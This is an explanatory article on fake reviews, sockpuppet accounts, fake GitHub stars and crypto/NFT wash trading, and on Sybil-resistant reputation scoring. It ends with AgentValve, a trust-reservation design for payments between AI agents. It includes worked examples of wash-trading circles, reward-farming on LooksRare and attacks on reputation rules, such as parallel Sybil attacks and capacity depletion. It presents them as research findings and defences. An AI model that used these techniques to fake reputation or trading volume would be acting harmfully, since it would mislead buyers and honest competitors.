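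Two accounts run by the same person were more likely than two ordinary accounts to appear in the same discussion at the same time. Some pairs posed as strangers and backed each other's arguments, but others did neither, and a second account can have an innocent purpose. The puppets' posts tended to be short, and other users and moderators were more likely to vote them down or remove them. This suggests that many puppets gained very little. But the method finds only people who did not hide their address, and more careful operators may have done better.

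In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered a more profitable use of fake accounts. They blocked 381 accounts on the English edition, a ring they named Orangemoody after the first account they found. Its members looked for businesses whose draft articles other editors had rejected, offered to get an article published for a fee, and later asked for further payments to protect it from deletion. The accounts made it look as though independent editors had written and approved the articles. The ring earned money, and the businesses got articles until the volunteers deleted 210 of the articles.

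On GitHub, where programmers publish code, users can give a project a star, and others take the number of stars as a sign of its popularity. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. It found six million suspected fake stars, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most of the suspected campaigns promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software. Among the rest, AI tools and blockchain projects were common. Projects that bought stars to attract attention benefited for less than two months, after which the stars became a handicap.

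A gain that lasts far less than two months is enough for a malicious project, because its owner wants a few people to download it before GitHub takes it down. A legitimate project that needs users for years gets much less from the same purchase.

### Who gains

Small and independent sellers appear in all the marketplace studies. They have less to lose than chains if they are caught, and customers who have never heard of them rely more on ratings. A seller's age matters too, at least on Taobao, where half of the brushing shops were no more than eighteen months old and a quarter had been open for less than six months. A weak record is a less reliable sign of faking. Yelp businesses with weak records were more likely to fake reviews, but the Amazon products with fake reviews had better ratings than their competitors.

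In theory, either good or bad sellers could be the ones who buy more fake reviews. In a 2006 model by Mayzlin, producers of poorer goods spend more on false praise, and customers are worse off. Dellarocas's model, also from 2006, can give the opposite result. If sales rise more and more steeply as a rating improves, the better seller has more to gain from another fraction of a star and buys more reviews. False reviews would then work rather like advertisements, and customers would end up choosing better products.

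The Amazon data fit the gloomier model better. Ratings fell after sellers stopped buying reviews, and they fell furthest for the youngest products. They should have held up if good but unknown products had been using the reviews to get started. This is an average, so some of the sellers may have had good products. On Taobao in 2014, an honest seller's new shop could easily go a month without a sale while competitors bought thirty points for about $30. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces help new shops promote themselves. A seller who buys points only to keep up with competitors still adds false entries to the record and makes it harder for the next honest newcomer to compete without buying points.

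The five brokers also took at least $46,000 between them in two months from commissions and tracking numbers. The workers earned little. Even among the busiest on one site, only about one in twenty made more than $7 a day. The marketplace may also profit for a time, because Amazon collects its commission of 8% or 15% on the reviewer's purchase and on the sales that follow. He and colleagues call this a possible conflict of interest, though a marketplace would lose far more in the end if its customers stopped trusting it.

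Fake reviews harm customers, who get a worse product than they expected, and honest competitors. A hotel with an aggressive neighbour may receive six undeserved bad reviews. Readers also learn to trust all reviews less, including the true ones.

### The law

Many of these practices were already unlawful when researchers measured them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires reviewers to disclose any material connection with the seller. Alabama Public Radio explained in 2013 that the Commission's guidelines treat a review by an owner, a relative, a competitor or a paid reviewer as false advertising, while it is a grey area for an owner to encourage customers to write reviews. Penalties were occasional. A cosmetic-surgery company, Lifestyle Lift, agreed in 2009 to pay $300,000 over false reviews of itself, and the Commission did not bring its first case over paid reviews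 on Amazon until 2019.

Since October 2024, a specific rule has banned businesses from writing, selling or buying false reviews, and from offering payment on condition that a review is positive or negative. The ban on conditional payment covers the Facebook refunds even when the reviewer used the product. The rule also covers reviews by insiders who hide their connection, and the sale of false followers and views on social media. The Commission can ask a court for civil penalties against businesses that knowingly break the rule.

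British regulators at first had to rely on more general laws. In 2012 the Advertising Standards Authority told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were honest and came from real travellers, because it could not be sure of either. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into misleading online reviews in May 2020. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned false reviews and paid reviews that conceal the payment. It also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The CMA can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

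## How does wash trading put false trades into ledgers that cannot be altered?

Financial markets had a version of brushing long before Taobao existed. In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are the same party or confederates. Suppose a dealer sells a thousand bushels of wheat from one of his accounts to another. He owns as much wheat as before and has taken no price risk, but the exchange reports a thousand-bushel sale, which other dealers may take as a sign of demand.

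The United States banned wash trading in its commodity markets in 1936. Victor and Weintraud (2021) quote the regulator's definition in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*. It covers deals that look like purchases and sales but take place "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". Buyers use trading volume to judge how many other people want an asset and how easily they could resell it, so false volume can distort prices. It also drives away traders who no longer trust the figures. Regulators can enforce the ban because brokers must verify their customers' identities, so an investigator can usually find out who owns the accounts on both sides of a trade.

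A public blockchain records trades without checking traders' identities, so one user can open any number of accounts at almost no cost. The buyer and seller authorise each sale with their keys, and afterwards anyone can read the record but nobody can feasibly alter it. Each sale also includes a real payment, which most reviews lack. Together, these features make blockchain markets the closest precedent for a public registry of dealings between agents.

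### A token sold in a circle

The best-studied cases involve non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital tokens that usually represent ownership of a picture or collectible. Most NFTs trade on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether (ETH).

Suppose the owner of accounts A and B wants a token to look sought after. The owner sends 1 ETH to A and 10 ETH to B from a third account, C. A buys a token from a stranger for 1 ETH. B then buys it from A for 10 ETH, and A receives 9.8 ETH after the marketplace's 2% fee. A buys the token back for 9.8 ETH, and B receives 9.604 ETH after the same fee and sends it to C.

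The ledger now contains two more sales, worth 19.8 ETH together, and the token's latest price is almost ten times what the owner paid the stranger. The owner still has the token and has paid 0.396 ETH in marketplace fees, plus Ethereum's fee for each transaction. The owner can use the rest of the money for more trades of the same kind.

La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *A Game of NFTs*, searched Ethereum's history up to 18 January 2022 and confirmed 12,413 wash trading operations. About 60% used only two accounts, and a third ended within a day. In more than half, the accounts received their starting money from a common source and later sent their funds to a common account. The source is often the address that first sent the accounts any money.

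In one case, three accounts traded a token among themselves at prices that rose from 0.66 to 12.5 ETH. The owner had bought it for 0.99 ETH and sold it to an outsider for 14.85 ETH, a profit of more than $44,000 after about $3,500 in costs. Few wash trading operations were this profitable. On the marketplaces that paid no rewards for trading, nearly two thirds of them never led to a sale to an outsider, and half of the rest lost money after fees. The average profit was 1.72 ETH and the average loss was 0.65 ETH, so the risk could be worth taking if the owner found a buyer who believed the price.

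It isn't clear that the false sales raised prices much. Von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *NFT Wash Trading*, found that the price of the next sale after a suspicious series was on average 31% higher, but prices were rising quickly at the time anyway. When they controlled for other factors, such as the age of the collection, the effect was insignificant in most collections.

### How much of the trading was false

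Some of the highest estimates of wash trading come from exchanges that do not record trades on a public ledger. Customers of a centralised crypto exchange hand their coins to the company, which matches orders on its own computers and publishes a list of trades without account names. The company can trade with itself or invent entries.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, therefore looked for signs of invention in the size of the trades. They took 448 million trades that 29 exchanges had reported between July and November 2019 and applied three tests:

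- In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a regularity known as Benford's law.
- People prefer round amounts, so genuine trades should bunch at them.
- Very large trades should become rarer at about the rate seen in other financial markets.

The three exchanges with a New York licence passed every test. The ten better-known unlicensed exchanges failed about a fifth of the tests, and the sixteen lesser-known ones failed about three fifths.

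Cong and colleagues estimated the amount of false trading by comparing round-sized trades with odd-sized ones, which usually come from automated programs. Suppose licensed exchanges have $7 million of odd-sized trades for every $3 million of round ones. If an unlicensed exchange reports $3 million of round trades and $27 million of odd-sized ones, this method treats the extra $20 million as false. Using a more elaborate version of this calculation, they estimated that 77.5% of the volume on unlicensed exchanges was false. The average per exchange was about 61% after they adjusted for differences in the exchanges' age and popularity.

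The estimate is based on the assumption that honest customers of unlicensed exchanges use trading programs about as much as customers of licensed ones do. If honest customers of unlicensed exchanges use them more, the estimate is too high. A cautious calculation from Benford's law alone gives 16.3%, though it misses any false trades whose first digits look natural. False trading was almost certainly common, but the tests can't show whether it made up a sixth of the volume or three quarters. The exchanges had a motive to inflate their volume because CoinMarketCap, where many customers looked for an exchange, ranked them almost exactly by reported volume. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange with 70% false volume rose by more than 25 places.

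On a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain settles each trade and the ledger records both accounts. Victor and Weintraud studied two of the first such exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, from 2017 to May 2020. They looked for groups of accounts that had traded in circles at least a hundred times, then searched within those groups for sets of trades that left each account with almost exactly what it had started with. The wash trades they found were worth $159 million and cost the traders about $478,000 in exchange fees. For about a tenth of the tokens on EtherDelta, almost all trades were wash trades. Most of the wash trades on EtherDelta were between an account and itself, which a simple check could have blocked.

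Von Wachter and colleagues looked for circles in the 52 largest NFT collections, and also for rapid resales at nearly the same price. La Morgia and colleagues covered far more collections but counted a circle only if they had further evidence of collusion, such as a common funder. A data scientist who writes as hildobby later applied four simple filters to Ethereum's NFT sales and described the results in Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum*. (Dune is a company that lets users search blockchain data.)

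| Study | Market | Share of trades | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | 26 unlicensed exchanges, 2019 | Not given | 77.5% |
| Victor and Weintraud | IDEX and EtherDelta, 2017–2020 | 4.0% and 1.3% | Not given |
| Von Wachter and colleagues | 52 NFT collections, 2018 to November 2021 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| La Morgia and colleagues | NFTs on Ethereum to 18 January 2022 | Not given | About 10% |
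| Dune | NFTs on Ethereum to late 2022 | 1.5% | About 45% |

Estimates of wash trading vary partly because of how it is defined. The studies of public ledgers count only patterns that fit a rule, and most present their results as lower bounds. A search for circular trades misses an owner who passes a token to a new account each time, because the token never returns to an earlier account. The statistical method can catch such trades, but it can also count honest trades as wash trades.

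The unit of measurement matters even more. Dune's figures of 1.5% of trades and 45% of volume describe the same sales. A trader can inflate volume with a few very expensive trades, because one sale at 1,000 ETH adds as much as a thousand sales at 1 ETH. Taobao's score counted orders, so its sellers bought many cheap ones instead.

The third reason is the venue. A marketplace called LooksRare opened on 10 January 2022, eight days before La Morgia and colleagues' data end, and accounts for 97% of the false volume they found. Without it, they would have reported about $88 million in false volume, or roughly 0.3% of the remaining trade. Von Wachter and colleagues concluded that wash trading was rarer than many observers thought. This was reasonable at the time but soon out of date, because their data stop in November 2021. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) cites both a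 narrow rule and a weaker motive to explain a median share of under 1% on the betting site Polymarket.

### When a marketplace pays for volume

LooksRare wanted to win traders from OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, and paid them in its own token, LOOKS, which they could sell for other currencies. Each day it divided a fixed pool of LOOKS among buyers and sellers in proportion to their trading:

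reward = (trader's volume ÷ total volume) × pool

A wash trade is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the marketplace's fee plus Ethereum's transaction fees. The owner doesn't have to find a buyer or persuade anyone that the token is valuable.

La Morgia and colleagues describe two accounts that sold one NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour. The sales totaled 5,734 ETH, or about $19.3 million. The pair paid 115 ETH (about $388,000), nearly all of it for LooksRare's 2% fee. They then claimed LOOKS tokens worth about $1.49 million, which left a profit of $1.1 million.

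Such a margin attracts other traders, and because the pool is fixed, every new trade reduces the reward for the rest. LooksRare's pool was at most 2,866,500 LOOKS a day in its first 30 days, worth about $11 million at the price the pair obtained. According to NFTgators' *LooksRare Volume Continues to Fall as Tiered Rewards System Loses Its Sparkle*, average volume in that period was about $550 million a day. The 2% fee on that volume is also $11 million, as we would expect if traders kept adding sales until the fees used up the reward. The closeness of the match is partly coincidence, because the price of LOOKS more than tripled in January and then fell almost all the way back (Fortune, 2022).

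LooksRare had argued, in documentation quoted in Coinspeaker's *NFT Marketplace LooksRare Tops $110M in Trading Volume One Day After Launch*, that nobody could count on a profit from wash trading. Traders would pay the 2% fee and typically a royalty of 5% to 10%, and they couldn't know their share of the pool in advance. A 5% royalty would have cost the pair about $970,000, most of their profit, and a 10% royalty would have left them with a loss, but La Morgia and colleagues list no royalty among the pair's costs. Uncertainty did little to discourage traders either, since the researchers found that about 80% of the operations on LooksRare that claimed rewards made a profit.

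The reported combined gains of $417 million are hard to believe. LooksRare could have released no more than about 26 million LOOKS in the nine days the data cover, so each would have had to be worth over four times what the pair received per token. The method credits each operation with the next claim its accounts made, so it may have counted the same claim several times, which would also inflate the success rate.

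On 9 February 2022, LooksRare's first reward phase ended and the daily pool fell by just over half. Trading volume fell by more than half at about the same time. The smaller pool was only part of the cause. Forkast reported that the developers had cashed out millions of dollars and that LOOKS had lost almost 60% of its value since 10 February, and a lower token price also shrinks the reward. At Forkast's price of $1.69, the new pool was worth about $2.3 million a day, a fifth of the earlier value.

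The false share of trading volume fell much later than total volume. Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets*, found that LooksRare's false share peaked at 98.2% and stayed above 92% until April 2022. It fell considerably after a further cut in May and reached 69.5% by January 2023. The delay makes sense if there was hardly any honest trade to begin with. If honest customers traded $10 million a day and total volume fell from $550 million to $275 million, the false share would fall only from 98% to 96%.

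The same explanation fits other marketplaces. X2Y2 also rewarded volume and charged a fee of only 0.5%, so a dollar of reward could pay for $200 of false sales, compared with $50 on LooksRare. Niu and colleagues classify 84% of X2Y2's volume as wash trading. Blur rewarded traders for listing tokens and bidding on them, but not for volume. Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2*, using hildobby's filters, puts wash trading at 11% of Blur's volume, while Niu and colleagues put it at 30%. The marketplaces also differed in other ways, but the choice of detection method can't explain such a wide gap between those that rewarded volume and those that didn't.

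As LooksRare and X2Y2 withdrew some of their rewards, false trading declined across Ethereum's NFT markets. Wash trades made up 36.2% of volume on 1 January 2023 and 1.8% on two days about a year later, according to The Block's *NFT wash trading volumes on Ethereum marketplaces hit lowest level*. Wash trading has continued where the aim is to attract buyers. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found it among meme coins, tokens that people buy largely because of a joke or a trend. Most of the suspected traders had bought and sold almost identical amounts of a coin on the same day.

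### What public visibility achieved

Because every sale was public, people with no connection to the marketplaces could find the false ones. Hildobby's filters flag a sale if:

- the buyer and the seller are the same address;
- the same two addresses also made the reverse trade;
- one address bought the same NFT at least three times;
- the buyer and the seller have the same first funder, or one of them first funded the other.

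The filters are open, so a critic can rerun them, inspect the flagged sales and propose a different rule. Nobody outside a centralised exchange can check Cong and colleagues' estimates this way, because the trade lists don't show which accounts traded.

Visibility did not prevent the trades, because Ethereum checks whether the seller owns the token and the buyer has the money, and a wash trade meets both conditions. Detection was also late. Hildobby published a filter for LooksRare in February 2022, when most of the first and richest reward phase was over, whereas the pair had made its eight sales in less than an hour. The false sales remain on the ledger, and everyone who calculates volume from it has to filter them out.

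A marketplace can use the public record to detect wash trades before it gives out rewards. Blur gave some of its tokens to people who had traded NFTs in the six months before its launch, and it excluded wash trades from the calculation. Traders whose wash trades were detected got no reward for them, but those who had hidden theirs better still did.

The ledger doesn't name the people behind the accounts either. Von Wachter and colleagues stress that none of their findings is conclusive evidence of crime or malicious intent, and *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) warns that a shared source of funds is not enough to establish a wash trade. In 737 of La Morgia and colleagues' operations, the money came from centralised exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance. A reader of the ledger can't trace the money past the exchange, because an exchange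 pays out to thousands of unrelated customers from the same addresses.

An exchange that checks identities could identify who received the money, and a regulator can demand those records. In 2020 the Canadian trading platform Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades in a settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission. The commission had accused Coinsquare's chief executive of directing staff to make the trades. They took place inside the company's own system, where no outsider could have traced them between accounts.

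## Can a scoring rule resist invented identities?

The operators of a public registry usually don't know who owns its accounts, but they could look for a scoring rule under which extra accounts give their owner no advantage. Whether such a rule exists depends mostly on whose trust the calculation starts from.

The problem got its name from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which examined whether members of a network can tell that two accounts belong to different parties when no central authority checks identities. Members could require every account to prove that it has its own computer, say by solving a puzzle that takes the weakest machine in the network a minute. If all accounts must solve their puzzles in the same minute, a party with a hundred times the weakest machine's computing power can still run a hundred accounts. If they can solve them at different times, one ordinary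 machine can solve the puzzles for any number of accounts. Members could also admit any account that enough existing accounts vouch for, but a ring that already controls that many accounts can vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

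A scoring rule therefore can't keep invented accounts out of a log. At most, it can make them worthless to their owner. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls a rule Sybil tolerant if it caps what an attacker gains, however many accounts the attacker adds. Such a rule doesn't identify which accounts are false.

### One ranking for everybody

We can draw a log of ratings as a graph, with a dot for each account and an arrow from customer to seller for each favourable entry. Most familiar scores, including the average a reader can compute from a registry such as ERC-8004, depend only on this graph and are the same for every reader.

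Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no score of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- It is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on an account's place in the graph, so renaming the accounts changes nothing.
- It is useful, at least to the extent that in some graph two accounts get different scores.
- It is Sybil-proof, so nobody can draw level with a higher-ranked account by inventing accounts and writing entries among them.

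The proof lets the attacker copy the whole marketplace. Suppose account T outranks B.

1. B's owner opens one new account for every account in the graph, including one called T′ to match T.
2. Wherever the original graph has an arrow, the owner writes the same entry between the matching new accounts. The log now holds two identical graphs with no arrows between them.
3. Imagine that each account swaps names with its copy. The picture is exactly the same as before, so a symmetric rule must give the same scores as before.
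4. T and T′ have just changed places, so their scores must be equal. B's owner controls T′ and has drawn level with T.

If the owner makes 99 copies instead of one, they hold 99 of the 100 accounts tied at T's rank. If T was the best account on the market, a reader who picks one of the top accounts at random will nearly always pick a fake.

A rule that uses only the arrows can't distinguish the copy from the original, because each graph is detached from the other. Preferring the larger one doesn't help, because the owner can build a larger copy. A real log also dates its entries, so a copy made in an afternoon would stand out. But a patient ring could build its copy as the market grows, and a rule that favoured old accounts would hurt honest newcomers. Few attackers would need to copy the whole graph. The proof does so because it has to work against every symmetric rule, but against a plain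 average, twenty ratings from A were enough to raise B's score from 3.0 to 4.7.

One way to resist invented identities is to give up symmetry and name some accounts that everyone trusts from the start. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, does this. Each account divides its trust among the accounts that have served it well, those accounts divide what they receive in the same way, and a fixed share always returns to a few pre-trusted accounts. A detached copy of the market receives no trust, because trust enters the graph only at the pre-trusted accounts. Somebody has to choose those accounts, which is why Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed.

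### Scores that start from the reader

A reader who has an account can tell the two identical graphs apart, because that account and the people they have dealt with are in only one of them. A personalised score uses this information by measuring how much trust reaches a stranger from the reader, directly or through intermediaries. Two readers may therefore see different scores for the same account.

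The best-known personalised score is maximum flow. Each arrow's capacity is the amount of trust that one account extends to another, which we can count in dollars. A flow sends dollars from the reader along the arrows. No arrow may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate account must leave it. The stranger's score is the largest amount that can reach the stranger.

Suppose a reader, R, is considering B, and the arrows are these:

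- R trusts M for $30 and N for $5.
- M trusts A for $10, and N trusts B for $20, because A and B once did honest work for them.
- A and B trust each other for $1,000.

R can send up to $10 to B through M and A, because M trusts A for only $10. R can send another $5 through N, so the maximum flow from R to B is $15.

Nothing on B's side can raise this figure, because everything that flows from R to B has to cross every cut between them. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from R to B. R's arrow to N and M's arrow to A form a cut, and their capacities add up to $15, so the flow can't exceed $15. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

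If the ring invents ten thousand accounts, and A and B each trust every one of them for $1,000, the graph gains $20 million of capacity, but all of it lies beyond the cut. R's score for B is still $15, and no invented account can score higher. Only R or M could raise the limit, by extending more trust to N or A.

Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow limits each invented account's score but not the sum of those scores. All ten thousand accounts score $15, so if R is willing to risk $15 on anyone with that score, R can lose $150,000. Nasrulin and colleagues' survey of attack strategies lists this as the parallel attack. The NetFlow rule, from Otte's *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (2016), addresses it by also limiting how much flow may pass through each account. Stannat and colleagues judge that this weakens the attack but leaves the rule poor at separating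 people who contribute from those who only take.

### What second-hand trust costs

R has never dealt with A or B and relies on what M and N think of them. Second-hand trust allows many more dealings than R's own experience would, but the ring exploits it. Several theorems describe how much of this benefit a scoring rule must give up to limit the exploitation.

*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies networks whose members do work for one another, such as passing on files, but cannot pay for it. Each member reports the work it has received, nobody can verify the reports, and a score approximates what a member has given minus what it has taken. The paper concludes that no reasonable score is Sybil-proof in such networks. A score is reasonable if accounts without any dealings don't affect the scores of others, names don't matter, nobody gains by misreporting,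 and a single favourable report from a known member can raise a stranger's score.

These assumptions make an attack possible. B does ten hours' work for R, then invents an account, S1, and reports that S1 did ten hours' work for B. R would believe this about a real stranger and can't tell S1 from one, so R does some work for S1. When S1's credit runs out, B invents S2. Signing the entries, as in an authenticated log, wouldn't help R, because B also holds S1's key.

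Seuken and Parkes treated this attack as taking no work. Stannat and colleagues disagree, because B had to do ten hours' real work before R would listen. If we count those hours, the proof shows only that B gains something, which could be less than B put in. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. The impossibility result holds again if we also assume that adding S2 beside S1 doesn't lower S1's score. B can then use the same ten hours to support any number of invented accounts, so the gain has no limit.

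Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had by then already counted the initial work as a cost and reached a similar result. They proved that a rule is open to unlimited exploitation if one known member can pass trust on to any number of strangers and nobody has a reason to misreport. Their paper also includes rules that give up some of this, all but one of them based on maximum flow:

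| Rule | Can a member's report win trust for a stranger? | Can members gain by misreporting? | What can B gain from invented accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Yes, for any number of strangers | No | An unlimited amount |
| Drop-Edge, variant 1 | Yes, until the member's credit runs out | No | A limited amount |
| Drop-Edge, variant 2 | Yes, at the member's own expense | Yes | Nothing |
| Same score for everyone | No | No | Nothing |

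Drop-Edge ignores reports from any account that is currently asking for work, so members can't improve their chances by lying while they ask. In variant 1, R keeps a tally of the work it has received from B and reduces it each time R works for someone on B's recommendation. B can let its invented accounts use up that tally and then use its own ten hours of credit in its own name, but it can get no more than that. Variant 2 prevents this by subtracting whatever S1 consumes from B's own score. But it also discourages honest recommendations, because M would lose score for recommending a real stranger and would do better to stay silent. No rule can have "yes", "no" and "nothing" in one row under the same assumptions about names and accounts without dealings.

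A cruder defence is to demand more recommendations. Seuken and Parkes describe a procedure that recomputes an account's score after removing each possible set of up to K other accounts in turn, and keeps the lowest result. With K equal to 2, two invented accounts can never produce an unlimited gain, because one of the calculations leaves both out. An honest seller then needs at least three recommenders whom the reader can reach. They had in mind people who have one internet address at home and another at work, and who would find it a nuisance to get a third. Where opening an account costs almost nothing, K would have to be so large that hardly any honest account would have a score.

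Stannat and colleagues prove that a rule prevents unlimited gain if it meets certain conditions, but these conditions also restrict what recommenders can do. Most importantly, all the accounts reached through one recommender must together score no more than a single account would. If D has worked with four good translators, each may then get only a quarter of the credit that D's recommendation would give to one. Scores must also shrink along a chain of recommendations quickly enough that the total stays finite, and an account with no path from the reader gets nothing.

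This is a modest kind of safety, because an attacker who receives five hours' work for every hour contributed would still count as contained: the ratio is finite. A cap on scores also doesn't always cap the work an attacker can obtain. Personalised PageRank, which scores accounts by following recommendations at random, starting from the reader, never gives an account a score above 1. Yet an attacker can obtain unlimited work under it with two accounts that recommend each other heavily.

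*Sybilproof Transitive Trust Protocols* (Resnick and Sami, 2009) models risky dealings between parties who keep trust balances for one another. A balance must cover the possible loss before a dealing can go ahead. If a party has no balance for a stranger, the balances along a chain of intermediaries can cover the loss. Resnick and Sami required that nobody should profit from splitting into several accounts, when the balances of all those accounts are added together. They proved that every protocol meeting this requirement will sometimes reduce the expected total of trust, even through a dealing that is profitable on average. This can leave a community with less trust to cover later dealings. They concluded that trust may grow faster in the long run if members limit their use of intermediaries.

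### MeritRank's three-way choice

Nasrulin and colleagues argue more broadly that a reputation system can't be general (able to record any kind of contribution), trustless (independent of any particular trusted party) and Sybil resistant all at once. They support this with three familiar designs. A trusted party that checks identities and computes the scores can handle any kind of work, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no trusted party, but they can establish only certain things. They can show that a computer stored a file, for example, but not that a translation reads well. Ratings from other participants are general and need no trusted party, but they are vulnerable to Sybils.

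The claim is presented as a conjecture, and three examples don't rule out a fourth design. It agrees with the theorems in the cases they cover. Cheng and Friedman's proof covers rules that treat all accounts alike, which is one strict reading of "trustless". A personalised score falls outside that proof only because it makes each reader a trusted party for their own calculation.

MeritRank keeps ratings but limits the damage invented accounts can do. It sends out random walks from a starting point, with each step following one of the current account's recommendations, and scores an account by how many walks reach it. If walks stop with a probability of, for example, 0.4 at every step, a walk that has reached the ring makes on average 1.5 further steps (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 and so on). Even ten thousand invented accounts share those 1.5 steps, however the ring arranges them. The rule also lowers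 the scores of honest accounts far from the starting point, since only about 22% of walks continue for three steps beyond any given account. A separate penalty reduces an account's score if most walks reach it through one particular intermediary. That pattern is equally typical of a ring with a single link from an honest account and a new seller with one customer.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested the rule on nearly three years of posts, votes and likes by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, the organisation that runs the cryptocurrency DAI. They picked an attacker at random from the ten members with the best reputations and had it add invented accounts every week. The rule also used those ten members as its starting points, so the attacker was in the best possible position. Early stopping and the penalty for single intermediaries each limited the attacker's gain, and limited it most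 when combined.

A third measure, letting old reputation fade, made matters worse. Fading gives recent praise more weight, and the attacker could write fresh praise every week. A rule like TrustGuard's, which gives extra weight to recent misconduct but not to recent praise, would not have this weakness.

### Spending trust instead of displaying it

The parallel attack succeeds because R's $15 of trust supports ten thousand payments at once. If each payment used up the trust that justified it, the first $15 payment would leave none for the other 9,999 accounts.

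Credit networks already work this way. Their members pass IOUs through people they know, and as Seuken and Parkes explain, a member who vouches for an invented account has to pay for what it consumes. Bazaar, a 2011 design by Post, Shah and Mislove, applied the principle to online marketplaces. When someone makes a purchase, it sets aside capacity along the paths from buyer to seller, and it removes that capacity permanently if the buyer reports fraud. A single company ran the marketplace and did the calculations.

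Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, adapt Bazaar to markets in which AI agents pay one another through a blockchain and no company is in charge. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer's software, or a service it consults, searches the public graph for one or more paths to the seller that can carry the price.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the paths. If any arrow has too little capacity left, the program refuses the payment.
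3. Otherwise the program pays the seller and reserves the amount on every arrow of each path, so that no other payment can use it.
4. The buyer reports on the work. After a positive report the program releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct arrow from buyer to seller, worth the price paid. After a neutral report it only releases the capacity. After a negative report it deletes the capacity permanently.
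5. If the buyer hasn't reported by a deadline, the program treats the result as neutral.

The total money honest agents have at risk with the ring at any one moment therefore can't exceed the total capacity of the arrows from honest accounts into it. In the example, those arrows are M's $10 and N's $20, so all honest buyers together can have at most $30 at risk. R's own limit is still $15. Invented accounts, staged jobs and payments inside the ring don't change these limits.

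The reservation system gives malicious buyers a new way to do harm. They can route payments through honest accounts and give negative reports, which deletes capacity that honest people need. Zhang and colleagues limit this by giving an attacker a way in, an arrow to an honest seller, only after the attacker has paid that seller and given a positive report.

Suppose paths may have at most four arrows. The attacker buys a $10 job from an honest seller and praises it, which creates a $10 arrow. The attacker then pays another honest seller $10 over a path that starts with this arrow and crosses three arrows between honest accounts. A negative report deletes $10 from each arrow on the path, so the attacker has paid honest sellers $20 and destroyed $30 of honest capacity. In general, if a path may have H arrows, an attacker can destroy at most H − 1 times what it has paid honest agents. Zhang and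 colleagues note that a more careful count gives a lower limit.

### What the tests measured

The designers built a prototype and ran it on a graph of payments between the owners of registered AI agents on Ethereum from late January to early August 2026. The graph had 1,055 owners and 1,628 arrows, whose median capacity was worth about $12 at the exchange rate they used. They marked five parts of the graph as rings and attached up to 10,000 invented accounts to each. Under two simple comparison policies, one counting positive reports and the other adding up reported sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts, reaching 10,000 times the original figure. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the capacity of the arrows leading into the ring.

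That result was certain in advance, as long as the program followed its own rules. The test is good evidence that the prototype works but little evidence of how real attackers would respond. Neither of the comparison policies had any defence against Sybils. The depletion tests are more informative. With paths of up to eight arrows, attackers on the Ethereum graph destroyed on average 3.6 times what they had spent. This was about half the theoretical limit of seven, because some honest arrows along the paths were too small to carry more. On artificial graphs built for the purpose, the attack reached the limit exactly.

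A payment over a single arrow costs between $0.04 and $0.21 to admit, depending on Ethereum's fees, which is about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. This case would be common, since 87% of the transfers in the data went to someone the sender had paid before. At the same fees, a single path of eight arrows costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and the most complicated route in the tests, with eight such paths, costs $0.67 to $3.35. The buyer's report adds a few cents. These sums are small for a $500 job, but even the cheapest route makes little sense for the tiny payments agents might make for a single web search.

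The more serious drawback is refused payments. Zhang and colleagues took 100 pairs of accounts that had some path between them and requested a payment of at most about $12 for each pair. In 44 cases the graph couldn't carry the amount by any route. The program admitted 50 payments when it could use up to eight paths of ten arrows each, and 13 when it could use only a single path of two arrows. Most pairs would do worse, because fewer than 2% of all possible pairs in the graph have any path between them. On artificial graphs with six arrows per account, nearly every payment went through when the limits were generous. It isn't known whether real markets for agents will become that dense.

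A sparse graph is also fragile. Deleting the most central arrow in the Ethereum graph cut off about 12% of the pairs that had a path, and deleting the top five cut off 30%. An attacker who could reach those arrows would do much more damage than one would expect from the dollar figures.

### What the guarantee assumes

AgentValve's limit depends on honest accounts extending little trust to the ring. Capacity first enters the graph from trust roots, which the designers assume to be honest. Whoever sets up the system has to choose these accounts, as in EigenTrust. A new buyer with no trusted contacts can make a first payment through a root, so a dishonest root, or someone who had stolen a root's key, might steer newcomers' money towards a ring.

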